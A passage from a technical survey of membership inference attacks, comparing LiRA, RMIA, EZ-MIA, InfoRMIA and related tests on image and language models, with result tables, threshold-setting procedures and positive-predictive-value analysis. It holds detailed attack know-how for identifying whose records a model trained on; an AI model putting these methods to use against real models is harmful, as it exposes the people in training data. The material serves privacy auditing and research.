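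Which approximation works best is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues tried five alternatives to the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10. The best was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each query. It reached a TPR of 1.5%, against 2.8% for Laplace. In a master's thesis, *Using Approximate Bayesian Neural Networks for Membership Inference*, Sucameli (2026) compared four approximations, including Laplace, using LiRA and BASE scores. Sucameli favours Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which builds its distribution of weights from those the network passes through late in training, and found that they could match a small set of reference models. A tester should therefore try more than one approximation, which takes little computing once the reference model exists.

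### Quantile regression

Bertran, Tang and colleagues proposed an early way to do without reference models in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023). The tester queries the target on known non-members and trains a separate model to predict a threshold for each record from the record itself. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold q should be the score that only 1% of similar non-members exceed. Quantile regression finds it by penalising errors unequally. With f as the desired FPR, the penalty for a non-member is

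(1 − f) × (score − q) if the score is above q

f × (q − score) if the score is below q

At f = 1%, the penalty is 0.99 for a threshold that is too low by 1 and 0.01 for one that is too high by 1, so the average penalty is lowest when 1% of non-members score above the threshold.

The extra model doesn't have to resemble the target and can be much smaller. But it learns from similar records, so *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* warns that it may do badly on unusual ones. Those are also the records most likely to be exposed.

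Bertran and colleagues reported that quantile regression was competitive with LiRA at low FPRs, but Liu and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. In their retest, quantile regression had a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing, and 2.6% on CIFAR-100. It also took more processor time than training eight reference models, mostly because of the search for good settings. Liu and colleagues developed a rival method and trained quantile regression on only a fifth of each dataset, so their retest may understate its performance.

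### Scores from the training run

A developer can also rank records by how their losses changed during training. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues do this in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* with a score called LT-IQR, which measures how widely a record's loss ranged over the training run, leaving out the extremes. An easy photograph's loss might fall from 0.05 to 0.01 within a few passes and stay there. A mislabelled photograph's loss might stay at 4 for half the run, then drop to 0.1 when the network memorises it. Both end up with a low loss, but the second has a far wider range and is probably much more exposed to membership inference.

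This takes almost no extra computation if the developer saves each record's loss after every pass. The developer can't add it after training, and an outsider can't do it at all. It also has a different purpose from LiRA, because the developer already knows which records are members and wants to find those that an attacker could identify. The score ranks records by risk, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* notes that such methods usually don't give a calibrated probability of disclosure.

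### Neighbouring records as a substitute for OUT models

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) keeps LiRA's offline formula but estimates the OUT mean and standard deviation from the target model's own outputs on other records that closely resemble the tested one. If the target's rescaled logits on these neighbours have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a rescaled logit of 5.5 on the tested record is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

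They find neighbours in two ways. The first is to pick the most similar pictures of the same class from the test set, with similarity measured by an image-recognition network. The second is to alter the tested picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Neighbours that are too different from the record provide little information about it. If they are too similar and the record is a member, the target's memorization of the record also raises its outputs on the neighbours, which hides the signal. The suitable distance varies from record to record.

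The second problem is smaller when the neighbours are queried on an early checkpoint, a copy of the target saved before it memorised individual records. The record itself is still queried on the finished model. With neighbours from the CIFAR-100 test set, this raised the TPR from 74.9% to 99.0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

The table gives the TPR at the same FPR for the strongest version, which uses generated neighbours and early checkpoints. The baseline is a method by Steinke and colleagues that ranks records by their loss. RelaxLoss is a defence that keeps the training loss from falling too far.

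| Training | Dataset | Loss only | Neighbours | LiRA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| No defence | CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| RelaxLoss | CINIC-10 | 11.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| DP-SGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| DP-SGD | CINIC-10 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

These rates are so high because Rita and colleagues tested only pictures with deliberately wrong labels, 500 per dataset. For ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, Carlini and colleagues measured an offline TPR of 7.1%. Mislabelled pictures are a reasonable stand-in for the most exposed records, but they are an easy case for this method. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", the target will rarely give "truck" a high probability for other frogs, so if it has memorised that picture, the high probability it gives "truck" stands out.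 The results don't show how well neighbours work for a correctly labelled picture that the target would classify confidently even without training on it.

The strongest version also had help that a real tester wouldn't have. Rita and colleagues tried 36 settings of the image generator, reported the highest score, and chose the checkpoint that revealed the most. An auditor can get similar help by planting mislabelled records, choosing the settings on half of them, and measuring the TPR on the other half. Even so, the spread between neighbours measures how pictures differ, while LiRA's spread measures how models differ, so the tail probability is another score that can rank records but doesn't give an FPR.

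Methods without reference models need particularly careful choices of non-members. *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a batch of 500 pictures came from a CIFAR-10 model's training data. Its non-members were photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy noise. The classifier gave both kinds a membership probability of about 0.04, and a batch of real members 0.93. But it also gave 0.84 to a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures that weren't in the training data. It had mostly learned to recognise clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which it could do partly from pixel statistics that don't depend on the model.

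### Predicting LiRA's success from the losses

Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, don't test individual records at all. They estimate the TPR that LiRA would reach against a model, using only the model's losses on its training data and on held-out data:

1. Find the loss that only 0.1% of the training records exceed.
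2. Compute the share of held-out records that exceed it.
3. Multiply this share by a constant, fitted beforehand on models that LiRA has already attacked.

The estimate relies on the loss test being good at ruling out high-loss records as members. Suppose 20% of the held-out records exceed the threshold. Training and held-out records come from the same population, so about 20% of the training records would also have exceeded it if the developer had left them out. Training brought nearly all of those records' losses below the threshold. LiRA detects these members best because the target model's output on them is very different from the OUT models' output.

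Dodd and colleagues tested the estimate on 10 image architectures and four datasets. They treated LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% as the true value, and ran LiRA online with 64 reference models. They also fitted a one-parameter line to each alternative.

| Predictor of LiRA's TPR | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Share of held-out records above the threshold | 3.6 points |
| RMIA with two reference models | 4.6 points |
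| AUC of the loss test | 6.8 points |
| LT-IQR | 6.8 points |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 8.6 points |

The error in predicted TPR was 3.8 points for architectures left out of the fit and 6.4 points for datasets left out. An error of 3.6 points is small for a model with a TPR of 40% but large for one with a TPR near the 8.4% that LiRA reached on the CIFAR-10 model. The predicted ranking of models is more dependable. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and measured TPR was at least 0.92, even when the fit had left that dataset out. A developer choosing among 50 training recipes could use the ranking to drop the leakiest ones without training any reference models.

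The method relies on a long tail of high losses among non-members. Dodd and colleagues use the AUC of the loss test instead when the loss distributions of members and non-members are nearly symmetric, as in the language models they tested. They choose between the two methods by how far the held-out losses depart from a normal curve fitted to the training losses and shifted to the held-out average.

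A predicted true-positive rate can't refute a differential privacy claim, because that requires membership decisions about actual records, with measured true-positive and false-positive rates.

### Estimating leakage from the weights

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* goes further and uses no data at all. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's singular values show how strongly it stretches the input in different directions. One summary of them is the stable rank:

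stable rank = sum of the squared singular values / largest squared singular value

A high stable rank means that a layer uses many directions about equally, as a random matrix does. The idea is that such a layer has spare capacity for memorising records. For example, singular values of 3, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 14/9, or about 1.6, while three equal values give 3.

The paper trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical records, and attacked each with online LiRA using 64 reference models. The table gives rank correlations with LiRA's results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The log α-norm, another summary of the singular values, combines their overall size with how slowly their distribution tails off.

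| Measure | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicts the AUC well, but not the TPR at a low FPR. It had no relationship with that TPR on CIFAR-10 and a negative one on Volkert. Even the log α-norm and the accuracy gap together explained less than a fifth of the variation in log TPR. The paper also suggests that stable rank mainly reflects network size, which an auditor already knows.

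These measures might still help a research data centre decide which of many models to examine first. The log α-norm, used alone to flag networks with a TPR above 1.5%, had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on Volkert. These AUCs are too low to clear a model for release, and they were measured on small networks without the layer types that modern image classifiers use.

### Why model-level estimates can't identify exposed records

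The estimate by Dodd and colleagues depends only on the two lists of losses, so it would stay the same if any two training records swapped losses. An estimated TPR of 8% therefore suggests that LiRA would find about 2,000 of 25,000 members, but it can't identify which ones.

A memorised record can have the same low loss as an easy one, so an attacker can't tell them apart from their losses alone. The attacker also needs some evidence of what the loss would have been without training on the record. This can come from an OUT model or from a substitute, such as the record's neighbours or its earlier losses.

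A model-level estimate can also miss a serious leak that affects few people. One fully exposed record in 25,000 changes the TPR by 0.004 percentage points, far less than the error of any of these estimates. A developer can use a model-level estimate to compare candidate models, but still needs a record-level test on the one it plans to release.

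## Testing language models, where reference models cost most

Training a large language model can cost so much that an auditor can't afford one reference model of the same size, let alone 64. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, usually in at least two stages. Pretraining uses a huge general collection of text, and the model typically sees each passage once. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller collection, such as a company's emails, often for several passes. Membership tests work far better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data.

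### One record, many predictions

The record is now a sequence of tokens, such as a sentence or an email. It has no separate label, because each token is the correct answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. A sequence of T tokens gives T − 1 predictions, and most tests use their average loss:

loss = −(sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)) / (T − 1)

Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide the memorised details that a privacy auditor most wants to find. Suppose a model predicts 100 tokens in an email and has memorised a phone number that takes up five of them. If training raised the probability of each of those five tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each fell by 4.5, but the average loss fell by only 0.22. Slightly more predictable wording elsewhere in the email could lower the average by the same amount.

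Reference models for language models also take more compute to train. Under a common pretraining rule known as Chinchilla scaling, a model trains on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the compute for each reference model grows with the square of its size.

### Why early failures were hard to interpret

Most researchers therefore tested pretrained models without training reference models. Some of their tests use the loss alone. The Zlib test divides the loss by the length of the compressed text to allow for repetitive passages, and other tests use only the least likely tokens. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that such tests performed poorly on pretrained models when members and non-members came from the same sources.

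Other studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many took members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. A test can do well on such data by detecting newer topics and names. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately mismatched members and non-members to measure this effect, which changed the AUCs of some tests by up to 0.42.

The alternative was to run strong tests on small models and datasets, as Carlini and colleagues did with a small GPT-2 trained on the same text 20 times. Such repetition is closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining. The failures on pretrained models therefore had two possible explanations: the tests were too weak without reference models, or the models retained too little of a passage after training on it once.

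### LiRA at pretraining scale

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained over 4,000 models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The models use the GPT-2 architecture and have between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Each trained on a random half of a pool of samples from C4, a collection of web text. The largest pool had about 100 million samples, so each model using it trained on about 50 million, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier studies of this kind.

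They ran LiRA online, usually with 128 reference models. They fitted the curves to the average loss because it worked better than averaged logits. On a 140-million-weight model, the average loss gave an AUC of 0.678, and averaged logits gave 0.576. On images, the rescaled logit had worked better.

Adding reference models helped, but with diminishing returns. On the 140-million-weight model, going from 2 to 16 reference models raised the AUC by a relative 13.3%, and going from 16 to 128 raised it by another 7.6%. Going from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%, and the AUC never reached 0.7.

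The table gives the AUC for models that saw each sample once, with about 20 training tokens per weight.

| Weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The TPR at low FPRs rose with model size up to 302 million weights, then dropped sharply at 489 million. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay roughly level because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain the result, since a few changed decisions have a large effect when the TPR is very low.

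Training settings could also explain part of the pattern. In another experiment, with a very different learning rate, a 140-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass, compared with 0.678 in the table. That gap is as large as many of the gaps between model sizes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Even so, the experiment mostly answers the original question. LiRA can detect membership after a single pass, so earlier tests failed partly because they were weak. But it needed 128 reference models to reach an AUC still below 0.7, so the average leak was also small.

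### More passes, or less text per weight

Training on the same text more than once made members easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. When they trained a 140-million-weight model for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

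Although the AUC rose, the two-pass model's TPR at low FPRs was no higher after the second pass than after the first, and at the smallest FPRs it was lower. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would conclude that repetition had made confident identification much easier, a conclusion this experiment doesn't support.

Dataset size had a less regular effect. Among 140-million-weight models trained for one pass on 50,000 to 10 million samples, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million samples and was below 0.7 at both ends of that range. One pass over very little text may involve too few updates for the model to learn much about any sample.

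When the dataset stayed the same, at about 8.3 million samples for every model, larger models had higher TPRs at each FPR. This experiment is stronger evidence than the table above, because Hayes and colleagues repeated it 16 times per model size, each time with a new target and a new set of 128 reference models. Whether larger models leak more therefore depends on whether their training data also grow.

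Samples used near the end of the model's single training pass were easier to detect, probably because later updates partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. Longer samples also tended to be easier to detect. Removing duplicates from C4 made no significant difference.

A high LiRA score did not mean that the model was likely to reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 samples with the highest scores on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability was 0.0067, and most were on the order of 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower.

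### LiRA and RMIA on pretrained models

The same study compared the two tests on the 140-million-weight model, using 10,000 population records for RMIA. With 8 reference models in total, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 128, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. LiRA was also ahead with two or four models, whereas on images RMIA had its clearest lead with those numbers. One model size is too little evidence for a new rule about which test is better with a given number of reference models, but it is a reason to check whether results from images hold for text before applying them.

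In the offline setting, RMIA beat LiRA in both AUC and TPR at low FPRs on a 10-million-weight model with about 64 OUT models per sample, even without RMIA's offline correction. However, the paper prints the misleading formula for offline LiRA described earlier. If its code used that formula, the comparison was unfair to LiRA.

Hayes and colleagues also ran a simple version of RMIA that ranks samples by R(x) alone, without the population records. Its AUC was about the same as the full test's, as expected from the argument about BASE. It also avoided the ties that limited RMIA at low FPRs.

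### Same training data, different decisions

LiRA can classify the same sample differently in two models trained on identical data. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million weights, on the same set of about 500,000 samples, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training batches. They attacked every target with the same 128 reference models and set each target's threshold separately to give the chosen FPR.

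The AUC hardly changed from one target to the next, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. For individual samples, they computed the flip rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen targets lead to different decisions. If B₁ of B targets lead to "member" and B₀ lead to "non-member",

flip rate = 2 × B₁ × B₀ / (B × (B − 1))

A sample that LiRA flags on 64 of the 127 targets has a flip rate of about 0.5. A decision counts as a coin flip if a 50% chance of being flagged can't be ruled out at the usual 5% significance level, which here means 52 to 75 flags out of 127.

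At an FPR of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of members were coin flips, compared with about 0.03% of non-members. Among members, 39.8% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. The problem remains at lower FPRs. At 0.1%, the decisions on about 15% of the correctly flagged members were coin flips, and 42% of those members had a flip rate of at least 0.4.

A LiRA flag on such a sample can be good evidence of membership, provided the test would rarely flag the same sample when it is a non-member. Hayes and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a correct decision is unreliable evidence because another equally plausible run would have reversed it. If LiRA flags a member on half of the possible targets, its errors on the other half are missed members, not false accusations. The experiment can't measure how often LiRA would flag each sample if it were a non-member, because all the targets had the same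 training set. It does show that little can be concluded from a negative result on one target, since the next run might expose the same person.

### InfoRMIA: a continuous score, then a score for each token

RMIA's ties are a particular nuisance on text, where a large set of population records is expensive to query. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, remove them with a version called InfoRMIA. Instead of counting the population records that x beats by a factor of γ, it measures the average margin on a logarithmic scale:

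InfoRMIA score = log R(x) − weighted average of log R(z)

Each population record z has a weight proportional to Pr(z), its average probability under the reference models. The tester no longer has to choose γ, and scores are no longer limited to multiples of 1/m, where m is the number of population records.

For a single target, the population records don't affect the ranking, as Tao and Shokri acknowledge, so InfoRMIA ranks records in the same order as BASE. The table shows results from offline tests with four reference models on GPT-2 models trained for one pass on AG News, a collection of news articles.

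| Test | Population records | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 100 | 0.857 | 0.0% |
| RMIA | 1,000 | 0.877 | 1.6% |
| InfoRMIA | 100 or 1,000 | 0.878 | 12.0% |
| LiRA | none | 0.864 | 1.8% |

With 1,000 population records, RMIA's AUC almost catches up but its TPR stays far behind, as expected if ties among the top scores were the cause. The size of the gain is uncertain. All the TPRs reported for the GPT-2 models are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 500 members. If it also had 500 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% would allow no false positives, and the highest-scoring non-member alone would set the threshold. The comparison is also weak evidence of how LiRA performs at its best, since LiRA had only four models and ran offline.

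The token-level version is a larger change. It treats each next-token prediction as a separate record and uses the other tokens in the vocabulary as the population. Its score for one token is

token score = log(p_target / p_ref) + KL

where p_target and p_ref are the probabilities that the target and the reference models give to the correct token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference models' predictions to the target's, over the whole vocabulary. Unlike the population term in the sequence version, it varies from one token to the next and can change the ranking.

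Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. The reference models give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the target gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first token is correct, the log-ratio is log 3 = 1.10 and the KL term is 0.37, which add up to a score of 1.46. If the correct token's probability had instead risen from 0.01 to 0.03, with the others shrinking in proportion, the log-ratio would be the same but the KL term would be only 0.01. The same ratio therefore scores higher when the change in probability is larger.

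This works on language models because they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The tester needs no separate population records or extra queries, but a service that returns only the correct token's probability would not be enough. To score a whole sequence, the tester can average the scores of its tokens.

The next table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for fine-tuned GPT-2 models, with one reference model. The ai4privacy dataset contains invented personal details, with their positions marked.

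| Data | Fine-tuning passes | RMIA | InfoRMIA | InfoRMIA, averaged over tokens | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.0% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% |
| ai4privacy | 1 | 6.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| ai4privacy | 4 | 26.0% | 27.2% | 23.2% | 10.4% |

Scoring by token did not make the test of whole sequences stronger overall, but it shows where in a sequence the leak is. On ai4privacy, private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the others, and two of the ten highest-scoring sequences contained no private tokens. An auditor who saw only sequence scores might therefore worry about harmless phrases and miss a memorised name in a long document.

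InfoRMIA gained little on pretrained models. Tao and Shokri tested it on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their reference model was a 160-million-weight Pythia model after its first training step, when it had learned almost nothing. At an FPR of 1%, where guessing would give a TPR of 1%, the average TPR over seven kinds of text was about 3%, similar to the much simpler Zlib test. Nearly all of this came from computer code. On the 6.9-billion-weight model, the TPR was 15.5% for code but between 0.4% and 1.3% for everything else. At an FPR of 0.1%, InfoRMIA averaged 0.3% on that model, compared with 1.1% for Zlib.

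### Fine-tuned models come with a reference model

The natural OUT model for a fine-tuned model is the pretrained model the developer started from, because it has not yet been fine-tuned. For many open models, anyone can download it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use it in a test called EZ-MIA, which trains no models and queries the fine-tuned and pretrained models once each per sequence.

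EZ stands for "error zone". The test looks only at positions where the target's most likely token is wrong. Where the target is right, the pretrained model was often confident too, which leaves little room for fine-tuning to change anything. Where the target is wrong, training on the sequence pushes up the correct token's probability strongly, even if another token remains more likely. The test works like this:

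1. At each error position, subtract the pretrained model's log-probability for the correct token from the target's.
2. Add up the increases to get P, and the sizes of the decreases to get N.
3. Compute the score, EZ = P/N.

With changes of +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3, the score is 1.8/0.3 = 6. With +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, it is 0.5.

Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on encyclopedia articles (WikiText-103) and two news collections (AG News and XSum), with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each. They compared it with a reference-loss test that uses the same pretrained model but averages over all tokens, and with SPV-MIA, which fine-tunes a reference model on text that the target generates. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights for three passes over the training data. For the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.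 The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Data | Target | Reference loss | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | GPT-2, full | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| AG News | GPT-2, full | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
| XSum | GPT-2, full | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| WikiText-103 | Llama-2, LoRA | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| AG News | Llama-2, LoRA | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| XSum | Llama-2, LoRA | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

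At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows ten false positives, EZ-MIA still found 14.0%, 9.8% and 33.1% of the members on the three GPT-2 models. These comparisons don't include LiRA or RMIA with reference models fine-tuned on similar data, so they don't show that an auditor who can fine-tune such models should switch to EZ-MIA.

The method of fine-tuning made an enormous difference. On XSum, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was:

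| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

Ilić and colleagues recommend considering this when choosing how to fine-tune. A developer should compare the two methods at equal quality, because a model that learns little from its fine-tuning data will also leak little of it. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and its protection appears to weaken as models grow, as the last column shows.

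EZ-MIA is less reliable on sequences of unusual length. In an experiment on GPT-2-XL, the false positives averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, so an auditor should set thresholds on non-members of similar length. EZ-MIA also has no equivalent for pretraining, where the only earlier version of the model has nearly random weights. Ilić and colleagues describe that case as an open challenge.

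### From one billion weights to today's largest models

Nobody can repeat the LiRA experiment on the largest current models. When trained on 20 tokens per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a million times as much computation as one with a billion, and LiRA would need 128 models of that size. Evidence about the largest models therefore has to come from smaller models or weaker tests.

The tests on models of up to one billion weights show that a single training pass can leave a detectable trace. Their results can't be used to predict whether the AUC stays below 0.7 in larger models, because they show no consistent trend with size. The increase with size on a fixed dataset suggests that larger models leak more, but developers also train them on more text, which may offset the increase. Passages repeated during pretraining are probably more exposed than the one-pass results suggest.

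Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. This bound holds only for tests that use the same information. LiRA reduced each sequence to its average loss. On fine-tuned models, EZ-MIA found several times as many members as a test based on average loss. A test that looks at individual tokens might also beat LiRA on pretrained models, though none has yet done so at this scale.

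The benchmark by Shi and colleagues covers larger models but uses tests without trained reference models. They applied 18 tests to the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the training data, and matched members with non-members. A classifier that saw only the words of each text had an AUC of 0.50, so it could not tell members from non-members. The best tests, including Zlib, averaged 0.68. The table gives Zlib's AUC by training stage. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses smaller, selected datasets, and post-training includes fine-tuning on example conversations.

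| Stage | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Mid-training | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Post-training | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Shi and colleagues report that overall scores levelled off between 13 and 32 billion weights, although Zlib's still rose slightly. They attribute the high mid-training scores to the kind of data, since sets of school mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. An average over all of a model's pretraining data would hide this difference.

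These results make it unlikely that pretraining data suddenly become easy to detect with simple tests at 32 billion weights. They can't rule out that a test could confidently identify a few passages, because most of the datasets had fewer than 500 non-members, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%. The evidence on fine-tuning larger models is more worrying. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights exposed nearly every member, and the TPR had risen with each increase in model size.

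## Setting the threshold and judging a positive result

For most published TPRs for LiRA and RMIA, the evaluator chose the threshold using the target model's scores on records already known to be members or non-members. An auditor inside the company can do this, but an outsider can't, because an outsider runs the test to find out which records were members.

### Borrowing a threshold from the reference models

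Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, in their 2026 paper *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, set the threshold without using the target's membership labels. The tester knows what every reference model trained on, so the procedure is:

1. Treat one reference model as the target and score all the records on it, using the other models as references.
2. Find the threshold that gives the intended FPR on that model's non-members.
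3. Repeat this for every reference model.
4. Apply the median of these thresholds to the real target.

The median is safer than the average because one unusual model can't move it far.

They tested this with 256 models per dataset, using each model as the target once. On CIFAR-10 with standard training and an intended FPR of 0.1%, the median threshold gave an average FPR of 0.101%, with a standard deviation of 0.022 percentage points. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 points, which means the median threshold worked about as well as it could have.

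It was less reliable at an intended FPR of 0.001%. That rate allows no false positives among 25,000 non-members, so each model's threshold depends on its single highest-scoring non-member. In models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, half of the thresholds differed from the median by more than 27%, whereas at an FPR of 0.1% half differed by more than 7.5%.

When they applied the median threshold to those models, the FPR averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One target with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 targets close to 0.002% would produce roughly these figures. A borrowed threshold may therefore work on almost every target but fail badly on one, and an outsider usually has only one target. Scoring records that can't be members should reveal such a failure, because far too many of them would pass the threshold.

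Pooling LiRA's variances over all records also solved most of the problem. The average FPR fell to 0.002%, and the TPR rose from 0.22% to 0.64%. Separate variances are usually better with this many reference models, but a tester should try both versions if the target model overfits little.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a tester checks a million people, of whom 10,000 (1%) were in the training data. With a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 0.1%, the test flags 400 members and 990 non-members. Only 29% of the people it flags are members. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If π is the share of members among the candidates,

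PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.002%, the test flags only 20 non-members, and the PPV is 95%. In the membership game, where half the candidates are members, an FPR of 0.1% is enough for a PPV of 98%.

Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the test's performance from the rarity of members:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The table gives the ratio of TPR to FPR that a test needs for a PPV of 95%.

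| Share of members among candidates | TPR ÷ FPR needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 |
| 10% | 171 |
| 1% | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 18,981 |

In the original LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 84 at an FPR of 0.1%. That is more than enough when half the candidates are members, but too low when 10% are. At an FPR of 0.001%, the ratio was 2,200, which is enough even when 1% of candidates are members, but that estimate is based on two or three false positives.

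The share of members, π, is often a guess, so Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend trying several plausible values. π also depends on what else the tester knows. If a hospital trained a model on data from 1% of the region's residents, π is 1% for a random resident but much higher for someone known to have been a patient there.

The PPV describes all the flagged records as a group. For a single record, the tester can multiply the prior odds by its likelihood ratio to get the odds that it is a member, if the fitted curves are trustworthy. Record A in the LiRA example had a ratio of 20, which meant a 95% chance of membership in the coin-flip game. If only 1% of candidates are members, the same ratio gives a 17% chance.

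*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* builds this step into BASE by adding log(π/(1 − π)) to the score and converting the result to a probability. This probability isn't a reliable PPV either. Suppose every IN model gives a record's correct label a probability near 1 and every OUT model gives it one near 0. The average is 0.5, so the ratio R(x) can't exceed 2. With π at 50%, the formula gives at most a 67% chance of membership, even when the target model's output makes membership practically certain.

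### How high should the bar be?

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) require an attack to have a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged records that are members) of at least 95% when members are 10% of the candidates. At a lower PPV, they argue, a person whose record is flagged can plausibly deny having been in the data. They also require the attack to work on an accurate model that doesn't overfit, use reasonable resources, and reveal something sensitive.

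These conditions suit the question of whether an ordinary outsider could prove something about a named person, but they are too strict as a general definition of a privacy threat. The condition on computation rules out any attack that trains two or more extra models, which excludes nearly every version of LiRA, however well it works. A PPV of 29% would not prove membership in court, but it would mean that a flagged person is 29 times as likely to be a member as a random candidate, and an insurer or a blackmailer might act on that. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use a moderate PPV to choose whom to investigate further.

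### LiRA against models that overfit less

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that published results exaggerate LiRA's power because the targets are more overconfident than models companies would release. They compared standard training with a recipe that used more image augmentation, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They then added transfer learning, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. All TPRs are for online LiRA with separate variances, using thresholds set from the target's own scores.

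| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stronger measures | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stronger measures, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stronger measures | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
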